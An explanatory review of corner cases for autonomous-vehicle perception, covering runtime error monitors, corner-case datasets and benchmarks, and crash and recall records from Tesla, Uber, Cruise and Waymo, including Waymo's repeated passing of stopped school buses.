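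They compared uncertainty with SelfOracle, a monitor that learns to reconstruct the training images and raises an alarm when it reconstructs a new image badly. The table shows the share of failures that each method predicted, averaged over warning times of one, two and three seconds.

| Condition | SelfOracle (unusual images) | Ensemble of five networks (uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and darkness | 95% | 100% |
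| Moderate weather | 84% | 89% |
| Sunshine, faulty network | 57% | 92% |

SelfOracle was better at predicting failures caused by weather than those caused by faulty networks. It predicted 82 per cent of the network failures one second ahead, but only 41 per cent three seconds ahead. A plausible reason is that a car leaving its lane records views that a good driver never recorded, so the error causes the unusual images rather than resulting from them. A test on unconnected photographs can't reveal this effect.

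The same effect may have helped the ensemble. Grewal and colleagues trained its five networks separately from the faulty ones and ran them on recordings of the failures, so the ensemble did not measure the faulty network's own uncertainty. They also counted false alarms only on sunny drives with a sound network. Alarms in fog that the car would have handled safely were not counted as false, so the study can't show whether uncertainty separates dangerous fog from harmless fog.

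### Harmless fog and harmful blur

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) counted those alarms in an aviation experiment, reported in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained a small object detector to find the runway in simulated images from a landing aircraft. One of their monitors measures each image's brightness, saturation, amount of visual detail and number of edges. It flags the image as unusual if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

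The test of the monitor used 2,212 images of new runways and copies of them with five kinds of artificial damage, each at three strengths. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed its box too loosely or added a false box. The table shows results for the unaltered images and four of the 15 damaged sets.

| Images | Contain an error | Flagged as unusual | Errors caught | Flagged images that contain an error |
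|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Densest fog | 29% | 95% | 96% | 30% |
| Weakest noise | 32% | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% | 31% |
| Strongest brightening | 61% | 100% | 100% | 61% |

Among the unaltered images, the detector was wrong about as often on those the monitor flagged as on the others. Flagging a fifth of the images at random would have caught roughly as many errors. The monitor flagged almost every image with the densest fog, although the detector still handled 71 per cent of them correctly.

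By contrast, frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, nearly doubled the number of errors, but the monitor flagged no more images than before. The blur evidently left the four measured properties within their usual range. A different measure might have detected the blur, so whether an image counts as unusual depends on both the image and what the monitor measures.

Another of their monitors compares the detector's internal values with those recorded during correct detections in training. It rejected 11 per cent of the unaltered images, fewer than the first monitor, and 38 per cent of the rejected images contained an error. It was much weaker on most of the damaged images. It caught 27 per cent of the errors in the densest fog and only 6 per cent with the strongest noise.

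A third monitor checks whether the aircraft is within its operational design domain, here a set range of positions and angles for landing. Using all three monitors, Dario and colleagues caught about half of the errors on unaltered images but unnecessarily rejected 31 per cent of all images. They consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because such damage is relatively rare in practice. That may hold for an aircraft meant to land only in clear daylight, but a shuttle in a foggy town would have to stop far too often.

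### From photographs to streets

Rarity predicts errors best when the whole image has changed greatly, as with extreme brightening or snow at night. It predicts them poorly for mild changes such as light fog, whose effect depends on the network and the task. Among scenes that resemble the training data, it predicts errors only slightly better than chance. Many of a vehicle's errors may occur in these scenes because it spends most of its time in them.

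The effect of unknown objects is harder to judge from the image classification experiments, which count an error whether a detector would mislabel the object or miss it entirely. A classifier with no label for bears is wrong about every bear by definition. A detector might draw a box around the bear and label it as a cow, in which case the shuttle would still stop, or it might draw no box at all.

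A classifier also gives each image a single label, whereas a detector may miss one of 20 people in a street scene. Schmidt and colleagues' score averages the network's responses over the whole image, so a missed person whose dark coat fills only a few pixels barely affects it. Fog changes almost every pixel and can affect the score much more, even when everyone remains visible.

Rejecting a picture also has no consequences in a benchmark, but the shuttle has to respond to every false alarm. If its detector processes ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent means three false alarms a minute. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vehicle that switches to a simpler fallback system when one monitor detects that its perception models disagree or another detects an unfamiliar scene. The paper reports that both monitors worked in a first evaluation, but this was qualitative,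 covered each monitor separately and did not test the switch.

The scores are easier to use after a drive, when a false alarm wastes only a few minutes of someone's time. If Yatbaz and colleagues set their trained monitor to flag half of the frames with a missed road user, about 27 per cent of the flagged frames would contain a miss, compared with 15 per cent of all frames. People labelling the flagged frames would find misses almost twice as fast as they would in randomly selected frames. They would still have to label a random sample of the unflagged frames, because those contain the other half of the misses.

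## Datasets collected as corner cases

Anyone who publishes a collection of corner cases needs a rule for choosing scenes, and that rule often shows what they mean by the term better than their written definition. Some collectors choose scenes for their unusual content, some save scenes in which a model misled a driver, and others script or edit scenes. Each rule excludes some corner cases, so a model that scores well on one collection may not score well on another.

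### Objects that don't belong on the road

Researchers at the carmaker Daimler staged one of the first collections, *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016). They filmed 112 video sequences of objects lying or moving on streets and outlined the obstacles in 2,104 frames. Without using a model, they chose objects that could plausibly end up on a road, such as a pallet, a tyre and a toy car. They did not measure how often each one ends up there.

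The first methods tested used two cameras to find anything that rose above the road surface. The best covered about 40 per cent of an obstacle's area on average, with three false detections per frame. These methods had no learned categories, so unfamiliar objects could not cause the errors they cause in a neural network. The obstacles were hard to find mainly because they were small and far away, sometimes on bumpy roads.

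Of the 35 kinds of object in the test part, 26 also appear in the part meant for training, so most are not new to a model trained on that part. The number of kinds depends on how the objects are sorted. Pinggera and colleagues count 37 in the whole collection, while the survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts 42, including humans.

Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) object in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that Lost and Found treats children and bicycles as anomalies, but not adults, even though children and bicycles appear in the Cityscapes training images. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) adds that the streets in Lost and Found resemble those in Cityscapes. Much of the dataset may therefore be similar to the training data of a network trained on Cityscapes.

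Chan and colleagues set a stricter rule for their anomaly track, where an object counts as an anomaly if it fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes used for evaluation. The track has 100 images from the web, with 26 kinds of anomaly, such as animals and unknown vehicles. In a separate obstacle track of 327 images, anything on the road that a car can't drive over counts as an obstacle, whether or not it belongs to a known class. In practice, the researchers chose obstacles that also qualify as anomalies, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

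This is close to the data-based definition of a corner case, and it excludes most of what the combination-based definition covers. Cityscapes has classes for people and cars, so the woman half hidden by a van at dusk would not count as an anomaly. Chan and colleagues point out that a car in a strange colour would not count either.

Since no Cityscapes class fits an anomaly, the benchmark tests whether a method can mark it as unknown. The main score is average precision, which measures how well the marked pixels match the labelled ones, up to a maximum of 100. A simple method based on confidence scored 28.0 for anomalies and 15.7 for obstacles, while the best method in 2021 scored 85.5 and 85.1.

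Pixel scores give large objects more weight, though. When Chan and colleagues counted separate anomalous regions and required a match of more than 50 per cent, the best method missed 115 of the 262 regions and raised 421 false alarms.

### From a million scenes to a thousand

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects its corner cases by searching existing recordings. To qualify, an object had to be both risky and novel. It was risky if it blocked or was about to block the vehicle's path, and novel if it belonged to none of the common classes in another driving dataset or was an unusual example of one.

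CODA has 1,500 scenes and 5,937 labelled objects. Of the scenes, 1,057 come from ONCE, a Chinese collection of about a million, and people picked the rest by hand from two other datasets. To find corner cases in ONCE, software grouped the lidar points into objects and removed buildings, trees and other background. It then discarded every object that a detector trained on millions of similar scenes identified as a common one. About a tenth of the scenes remained, and people selected the 1,057 from these.

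Because this rule relies on a detector, it selects objects partly by the detector's errors. For example, the software drops a cyclist carrying a ladder if the detector recognises the cyclist, but can keep the cyclist if it doesn't. Li and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it keeps hard examples of common classes. But a better detector would have left a different collection, so the 0.1 per cent of ONCE scenes that remained isn't a pure measure of rarity on the road.

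Detectors did badly on CODA. They were scored by average recall, which is the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well the boxes must fit. The best detector fell from 40.4 per cent on its usual test images to 12.8 per cent on CODA. Even when a box had to overlap the object by only half, it found 23.2 per cent of the objects. On the part of CODA taken from ONCE, where a detector had filtered the candidates, the best detector's average recall was 10.2 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that their filter finds harder cases, although the ONCE part also differs from the rest in its cities and objects.

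Part of the fall comes from how datasets are labelled. More than 90 per cent of CODA's objects belong to classes outside the common list, and traffic cones and barriers make up a majority. Cones are not rare on roads, but annotators of many datasets leave them unlabelled, so detectors learn to treat them as background. Missing a cone is therefore consistent with a detector's training, but it is still dangerous if the cone is in the vehicle's path.

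The fall was smaller for familiar classes but still averaged more than 21 percentage points. New cities and cameras could explain some of it. Rain and darkness probably explain little, because only 4 per cent of the scenes are rainy and 9 per cent were recorded at night.

### Waymo's 0.03 per cent

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's public collection of 4,021 driving segments as situations that occur with a frequency below 0.03 per cent. That figure is the share of driving that remained after selection, not a limit that each situation had to meet.

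In a check of 6,391,012 recorded miles, automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 per cent, and people then kept roughly 30 per cent of those. The remaining miles, about 2,070, are 0.032 per cent of the total, slightly above the stated limit. Nobody estimated how often each kind of situation occurs. The rules cover furniture on the road and cyclists losing control, but also merging on a freeway and complex interactions at stop signs, which many drivers encounter every week.

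The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the rarity of scenes from the collection and other datasets from 0 to 100. Waymo's scenes scored highest, but the scoring instructions included complexity and risk as well as unusual factors, so a dangerous everyday scene could score as rare.

The automatic rules are also biased because they rely on labels from Waymo's own perception software. If the software missed a pedestrian, a rule about pedestrians behaving unexpectedly might never select the scene. Such scenes are the most valuable to a tester looking for perception errors. Searches with Gemini and manual selection may recover some of them.

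Models that enter Waymo's benchmark predict a path for the car. Human raters give three possible paths in each scene a score of up to 10, and a predicted path earns the score of a rated path that it follows closely. Paths far from all three get 4, so even a hopeless model can't score lower. The submissions from 2025 that Xu and colleagues describe lie close together:

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
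| Poutine | Vision-language | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | Vision-language | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | Vision-language | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.543 |

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, placed first and second-last. The winner's training rewarded high scores on the benchmark's own metric, which probably helped. Training on the rare scenes seems to help only a little. In a separate test, it raised a simple model's score from 7.14 to 7.22, and giving the model more cameras added another 0.08.

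### Driving by the network's view

*A-Eye* describes a rig that collects scenes where driving fails, using two people who share control of one car in the CARLA simulator. The "semantic driver" sees only the car's speed, the state of the traffic lights and the output of a segmentation network, in which coloured areas stand for road, cars, people and so on. The safety driver sees the normal simulated view and brakes or steers when the semantic driver is about to do something dangerous. The computer then saves the last three seconds as a corner case.

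This is the error-based definition with an added test of relevance. The rig saves nothing if the network labels a distant pedestrian as a tree and the car passes safely, or if the human driver recognizes the mistake. The drivers learned to ignore areas that briefly looked like a car or a pedestrian, because the preceding frames had shown nothing there. An automated planner might have braked hard for those areas.

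The researchers wanted many failures quickly, so they stopped training the network after five passes through the data. The safety driver then had to intervene every 3.34 kilometres on average. The researchers collected 50 cases involving pedestrians, totalling 1,500 frames, and replaced the same number of original training frames with them. They then trained a new network on this mixture for 200 passes.

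Frames with near-collisions also contain more pedestrian pixels, so the researchers trained another network, as a control, on ordinary scenes with about as many pedestrian pixels. The table shows the overlap between predicted and true pedestrian areas, averaged over five training runs, where 1 means perfect overlap.

| Training images | 21 new corner cases | 21 ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.460 | 0.494 |
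| More pedestrians | 0.540 | 0.559 |
| With the 50 corner cases | 0.568 | 0.538 |

The paper's figures show that extra pedestrians alone improved pedestrian detection, although the paper states that they did not. About three quarters of the gain on the new corner cases came from the extra pedestrians. Using the collected cases added a further 0.028 there but gave slightly worse results than the control in ordinary scenes.

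Drivers also tested the three finished networks without knowing which was which. The network trained on the corner cases went an average of 13.8 kilometres between interventions, compared with 7.5 for the control and 7.7 for the original. This is encouraging, but chance could have produced the difference, since it rests on 11 interventions for the corner-case network and 21 for the control over similar distances.

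*survAIval* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2023), the follow-up to A-Eye, used the same rig to compare networks in different weather. It tested each network over two hours of driving in each condition, in runs that ended at the first corner case or after ten minutes. The table gives the number of corner cases.

| Condition | Trained in clear weather | Retrained for that condition | Retrained for rain, fog and night |
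|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4 | – | 1 |
| Rain | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Fog | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Night | 17 | 1 | 3 |

Two hours of simulated night driving produced 17 corner cases with one network and only 1 with another. A team that saved the 17 scenes as a test set would have a good record of the first network's weaknesses, but the second network might pass nearly all of them and fail on scenes that are not in the set.

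Rain lowered the first network's pedestrian overlap from 0.487 to 0.368, but the safety driver intervened only one more time than in clear weather. Kowol and colleagues urge caution because the study has only 48 corner cases.

### Scripted scenes and edited hazards

A team that designs its own scenes doesn't have to wait for a rare event or a failure. *3CSim* (Čávojský, Šlapak et al., 2024) provides 32 scenarios for the CARLA simulator, each of which can be run in nine kinds of weather, for a total of 288 versions. Testers can also vary the timing and traffic.

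The scenarios fall into three groups. In a state anomaly, something looks like what it isn't, such as a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. In a behaviour anomaly, a road user does something unexpected, such as driving the wrong way down a one-way street. In an evidence-based anomaly, an earlier sign warns of the hazard, as when a football rolls into the road ahead of a child.

A tester can rerun a scenario with only one setting changed, for example to find out whether a planner that avoids falling luggage in sunshine also avoids it in fog. The scenarios mainly test how the car reacts, and Čávojský and colleagues published them without scores for any model. The selection depends on what the designers found strange, such as a billboard advertising "Carla Cola".

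*ExceptionDrive* adds a single hazard to real driving scenes. It combined each of 850 nuScenes scenes with each of 21 kinds of hazard, such as a person emerging from behind an obstacle or a collapsed road surface. A vision-language model filtered the 17,850 combinations for plausibility and selected where to place the hazard. An image editor then inserted it into the relevant camera views, and a model reviewed the result. This left 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. Human reviewers checked 168 pairs and accepted 163.

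Both scenes in a pair have the same street, light and surrounding traffic, and the planner gets the same route command and driving history. If its path changes, the cause must be either the edit or randomness in the planner. In an ordinary collection without such pairs, a planner's failure at a rainy junction with a fallen tree could be due to the tree, the rain or the shape of the junction.

Comparing the pair shows the effect of the edit, which isn't quite the same as the effect of the hazard. As with the generated test images discussed earlier, a planner could react to a blurred edge or an odd shadow left by the edit. A second edit that put a harmless object beside the road would help separate the effect of the hazard from the effect of editing.

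Seven planners predicted paths that entered the hazard area in 78 to 92 per cent of the edited scenes. The four that use vision-language or similar multimodal models did so in 79 to 83 per cent. ST-P3, a camera-based planner from 2022, had the lowest rate, at 78.1 per cent. AutoVLA, which scored close to the others in Waymo's benchmark, had a rate of 82 per cent.

These rates show that the planned paths were unsafe, but not whether the planner missed the hazard or detected it and responded badly. Impromptu VLA changed its path more than any other planner but still entered the hazard area in 79 per cent of the scenes, so it evidently reacted to many of the edits without avoiding the danger.

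The developers also asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, to choose among five responses, such as slowing down or stopping. It chose an acceptable response in 51.9 per cent of cases, and in 70.7 per cent when another model first described the hazard using the benchmark's list of hazard types. The improvement might be smaller for hazards missing from that list.

Using a model as the reviewer introduces its own bias. The reviewer has to confirm that the hazard is visible and the conflict is clear. A woman in a dark coat who is barely visible against a dark street could fail that check, even though she is the sort of pedestrian a detector might miss.

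### How the collections age

Scores on the older collections have risen a great deal. The table gives average precision for five methods, taken from Mu, Chen and Xu's (2026) comparison in *LARAD*. The last column uses a version of Lost and Found with revised labels.

| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1 | 5.0 | – |
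| RbA (2023) | 90.9 | 91.8 | 70.8 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 | 93.2 | 74.8 |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9 | 88.9 | 93.6 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 | 90.6 | 77.8 |

The two methods from 2026 rank differently depending on the collection, so the collection someone tests on could determine which detector they choose for "corner cases". PixOOD does much better on the small obstacles in Lost and Found and much worse on the anomalies, which are often large. Mu and colleagues explain that their method relies on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to tiny, isolated objects.

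A detector with high average precision can also still raise false alarms. When set to catch 95 per cent of the anomalous pixels, LARAD wrongly flags 2.5 per cent of the ordinary ones. In an image of two million pixels, that is up to 50,000 wrongly flagged pixels.

Some of the progress may come from a change in the models' training data. Chan and colleagues defined an anomaly relative to Cityscapes but let participants train on other data. LARAD starts from DINOv2, a network already trained on a vast range of images, presumably including many animals. The benchmark still counts a cow as an anomaly because it is outside the Cityscapes classes, but for such a network a cow is no longer a corner case under the data-based definition.

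Matching image features with text can help in a similar way. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that this raised an earlier network's score on Lost and Found from 46.0 to 69.5.

Mu and colleagues argue that the field has focused too much on strange-looking objects and neglected ordinary ones in the wrong place. A traffic cone, for example, is harmless at the roadside but dangerous in the middle of a lane. To teach their network the difference, they cut background objects out of Cityscapes images and pasted them onto the road, creating more than 6,000 training images. These examples fit the combination-based definition of a corner case, although the task began with unknown objects.

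CODA-LM is a successor to CODA for vision-language models. According to *AppleVLM* (2026), it has 9,768 images, each with a ChatGPT-generated question and answer, and GPT-4 grades a model's answers from 1 to 100. *Towards Safe Mobility* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists human checking as part of the process and notes that the images show only the view ahead.

*Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) describes the grade as a measure of how closely an answer matches the reference text in meaning. The grade therefore can't be compared with the 12.8 per cent that detectors reached on CODA. A model may earn a fair grade for describing the street well even if it omits a pushchair near the kerb, but a detector that drew no box around the pushchair would have missed it.

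When scenes are chosen for their content, their description stays accurate as models improve. A team can keep using a scene with a pallet on the road, for example, to check that a new detector hasn't lost an ability the old one had. Scenes saved because one network failed on them are useful for the same check, but the share that a new network gets wrong is a poor estimate of its error rate. Even a retrained network that is no better overall would tend to pass some of them, because the set contains only scenes that the old network got wrong.

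## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

Crashes and recalls show which scenes caused trouble in actual driving, rather than which scenes researchers picked for a dataset. Two American agencies publish most of the detailed records. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. In several of the best-known cases, the car had detected the object that it hit or should have stopped for. The mistake came later, when the software predicted what the object would do or decided how to respond, so a test that checked only for missed objects would not have caught it.

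### A trailer, a bicycle, a bus and a pole

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under a trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The car was using Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. Ouyang and colleagues' example of a white trailer under a bright sky follows this account.

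The NTSB's 2017 report suggests a simpler explanation for the 2016 crash than the trailer's white paint. Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, and the system didn't identify this one. It might therefore have missed a dark trailer under a grey sky too, and it is still unclear how much the white paint contributed. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, before sunrise. A tester who listed "vehicle crossing ahead" as a single condition could have flagged the risk of both crashes.

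An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any pedestrian crossing. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's developers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings.

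The car was travelling at about 70 kilometres per hour and was roughly 109 metres away when it first detected her. By Kaul and colleagues' formula, braking at 1.8 metres per second squared would have been enough to avoid hitting her. The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, the car would have needed to brake at almost 11 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres allow. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

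Whether this counts as a corner case under the error-based definition depends on the test oracle. The detector passes if the oracle checks only the position of the box, but fails for several seconds if the class must also be correct. Checking a metamorphic relation could have exposed the problem without labels, since an object's class shouldn't change from vehicle to bicycle from one moment to the next. A combination plan that included pedestrians away from crossings and people pushing bicycles would also have included this scene. It isn't clear whether the car would have handled a pedestrian without a bicycle correctly.

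The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists issues it examined beyond perception, including testing procedures, oversight of the safety driver and the company's safety culture.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at about 16 kilometres per hour. Cruise explained that the car had detected the bus but predicted how its rear section would move based on its front section, which was no longer in view. The car therefore braked too late. Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles.

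A test that checked only whether the system drew a box around the bus would have missed this fault. A simulator test that compared the bus's predicted motion with its true motion would have found it, if someone had thought to simulate an articulated bus whose rear section blocks the view of the front. The incident supports the combination-based definition, though the explanation comes from Cruise itself.

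In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley at about 13 kilometres per hour, and Waymo recalled 672 vehicles. The alley's poles stood at road level with no kerb. Waymo explained that its software had given the pole a low damage score and that its map showed no hard road edge there. The car had evidently detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it. A search for corner cases by expected loss would also have underestimated that harm if it had taken its weights from the same software.

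Later Waymo recalls also concerned fixed hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles with software that could let them hit roadway barriers. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" even after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

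School buses are common and familiar, and the rule for passing them is simple. When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, drivers in Texas have to stop and stay stopped. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in 2025 and 2026.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident that prompted the first investigation. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a bus that was letting pupils off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, past the extended stop arm. According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (2025), Waymo said the car could not see the lights or the stop sign. That may explain why the car set off, but it explains less well why the car continued past the arm.

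Waymo gave a different cause for a wider set of incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. While a car waited for a school bus, its software could classify it as blocking the bus and make it drive on to clear the way. The feature already existed, but it caused this behaviour only after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do.

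On this account, the car had recognised the bus, because it was already yielding to it. The fault lay in prediction and in the choice between two aims, so it isn't clear that more pictures of school buses would have helped. But the report doesn't rule out perception errors in other incidents, and the update that removed the fault also changed other aspects of how the cars behave around school buses.

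Searching for errors in one version of a system also misses faults that later versions introduce. A search in July 2025 could not have found this fault because the August release introduced it. If Waymo had rerun a fixed set of school-bus scenes on every release, it would have had a better chance of noticing the change. The scenes need not have been rare. In its questions to the company, NHTSA distinguishes buses that are preparing to load passengers, loading them or finishing. A tester could combine those stages with the direction of approach, the number of lanes and the behaviour of other traffic.

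Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If those records are right and the earliest violation was in May, it happened about three months before the August release, so the release can't have caused all of the violations.

### After the update

Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025. In a letter dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the Austin school district (Austin ISD) counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software, so these five violations are weak evidence that the update failed.

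The later incidents are stronger evidence. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, five more than about eight weeks earlier, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. If three of those weeks were holidays, the rate was about one per school week, which is lower than before but based on very few incidents.

In early December, the district lent Waymo its car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said that "another two or three violations" followed. In a March 2026 headline, Wired reported that the attempt hadn't worked.

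Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that Waymo called the exercise a joint collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo said it was still reviewing what it had learned, and reported "material improvement" since the software updates. The emphasis on light patterns suggests that Waymo's engineers also had doubts about perception, although the recall report attributes the problem to prediction.

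Two or three violations after the test don't quite show that retraining failed. Waymo may not yet have retrained anything on the new recordings, or the cars involved may not have had the retrained software installed. Koopman's suspicion about end-to-end learning may not apply either, because Waymo's recall report describes something closer to a conflict between two explicit priorities.

Almost a year later, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. The update didn't end the violations, but it may still have made them less frequent, since the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix and the period afterwards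 was much longer.

Waymo recalled robotaxis in June 2026 after some had driven past signs closing freeway ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide.

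One Waymo recall covered 4,488 vehicles and temporarily kept them off freeways. Restricting where a system operates is one of the remedies in ISO 21448. A second recall, filed the same day, concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. When a car drives past a closure sign, its path alone doesn't show whether the error was in perception or planning.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

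One of the Austin incidents centred on a human error. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction in daylight, in clear weather and on a dry road. It was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

The Waymo car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises driverless cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car started moving.

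The stop was correct, and the question shows doubt rather than a wrong output. If the assistant had answered "Yes", the car would probably have waited, and there would have been no incident to investigate. A tester therefore can't count this as a school bus that the perception system missed. The expected-loss definition fits best because it flags scenes that a system is unsure about. The combination-based definition hardly applies, since a school bus on a clear, dry morning is a very ordinary scene.

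Koopman argues that robotaxis can't currently operate widely without such assistants, and that the arrangement works only if the car knows when to ask and the assistant understands the scene, has enough time and control to help, and gives the right answer. In Austin the car asked, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. Koopman adds that it is unreasonable to expect a car that asked for help with a traffic light to notice that the assistant got the colour wrong.

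Training the detector on this scene might raise its confidence enough that the car wouldn't request help next time, but it wouldn't prevent assistants from giving wrong answers in other scenes. In December 2025, NHTSA had already asked Waymo how it decides, with or without an assistant, that a car may pass a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use these assistants.

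### Many rare failures

The school buses were a common and persistent problem. Koopman's heavy-tail argument is instead about a huge number of problems that each hardly ever occur. A distribution's "tail" is its low-probability end, and it is heavy if the rare events there add up to a large share of the total.

Suppose a fleet has 300 dangerous failures a year. Ten familiar kinds of event cause 100 of them, ten each. The other 200 come from 100,000 rare kinds, each causing a failure about once in 500 years. Engineers fix the ten familiar kinds, then fix each rare kind as soon as it causes a failure. Assume each fix works perfectly, but only for its own kind of event. The table compares this fleet with one whose other 200 failures come from just 100 kinds, each causing two a year.

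| Stage | Failures a year with 100,000 rare kinds | Failures a year with 100 less common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 300 |
| After fixing the ten familiar kinds | 200 | 200 |
| After one more year of fixes | 199.6 | 27 |
| After ten more years of fixes | 196 | 0 |

In the first fleet, the engineers fix about 200 kinds of event in a year, but almost none of those would have recurred soon anyway. Their test suite grows and the fleet passes all of it, yet the failure rate barely changes. Koopman, Kane and Black relate this to the pesticide paradox from software testing, which holds that a system debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find.

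The argument depends heavily on the assumption that each fix repairs only one kind of failure. If every fix also repaired 500 of the rare kinds, picked at random, one year's 200 fixes would cut the remaining failures from 200 to about 73. Retraining on one oddly dressed pedestrian may well help with others, and this is a large part of the case for learned systems. But the school bus cases suggest that a fix may not even cover every failure of its own kind.

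Nobody has published a measurement of how heavy the tail is for a robotaxi fleet, and any count would depend on how finely events were divided into kinds. In Koopman's illustration in *Coverage Driven Metrics*, which is milder than the table, the most common 10% of edge cases cause 90% of the failures. Fixing that 10% would reduce failures tenfold, but a driverless vehicle may need to be far safer than that.

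Combination testing builds scenarios from familiar parts, so it can cover some rare events before they happen. It would have helped with the bus that a Cruise vehicle hit, but it can't cover a hazard that nobody has listed.

### "Edge case" as an excuse

Koopman complains that "edge case" has become a public relations excuse. Koopman names no particular statement but describes the familiar online replies that the situation was rare, nobody was hurt, and the cars are always improving. Koopman answers that "getting lucky doesn't scale" and that severity matters more than frequency.

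Some company statements fit the complaint that companies use rarity as an excuse. Tesla called the circumstances of the 2016 impact extremely rare, which looks less convincing after the similar crash in Delray Beach. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the bus collision unique, but he was hardly excusing it, since he also wrote that the company did not expect its cars to hit the back of a city bus under any conditions.

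Waymo acknowledged a software problem in the school bus cases and said that its cars "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle", according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The school district's letter describes a car that drove past a bus moments after a pupil had crossed in front of it, while the pupil was still in the road. The two accounts are compatible if the pupil had already left the car's path.

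Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than people at handling school buses, and that it refused to suspend service around school hours. Waymo told Fox 7 Austin that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks. Even if that figure is right, it is little evidence of how the cars handle school buses, since a car can have few crashes and still pass school buses illegally.

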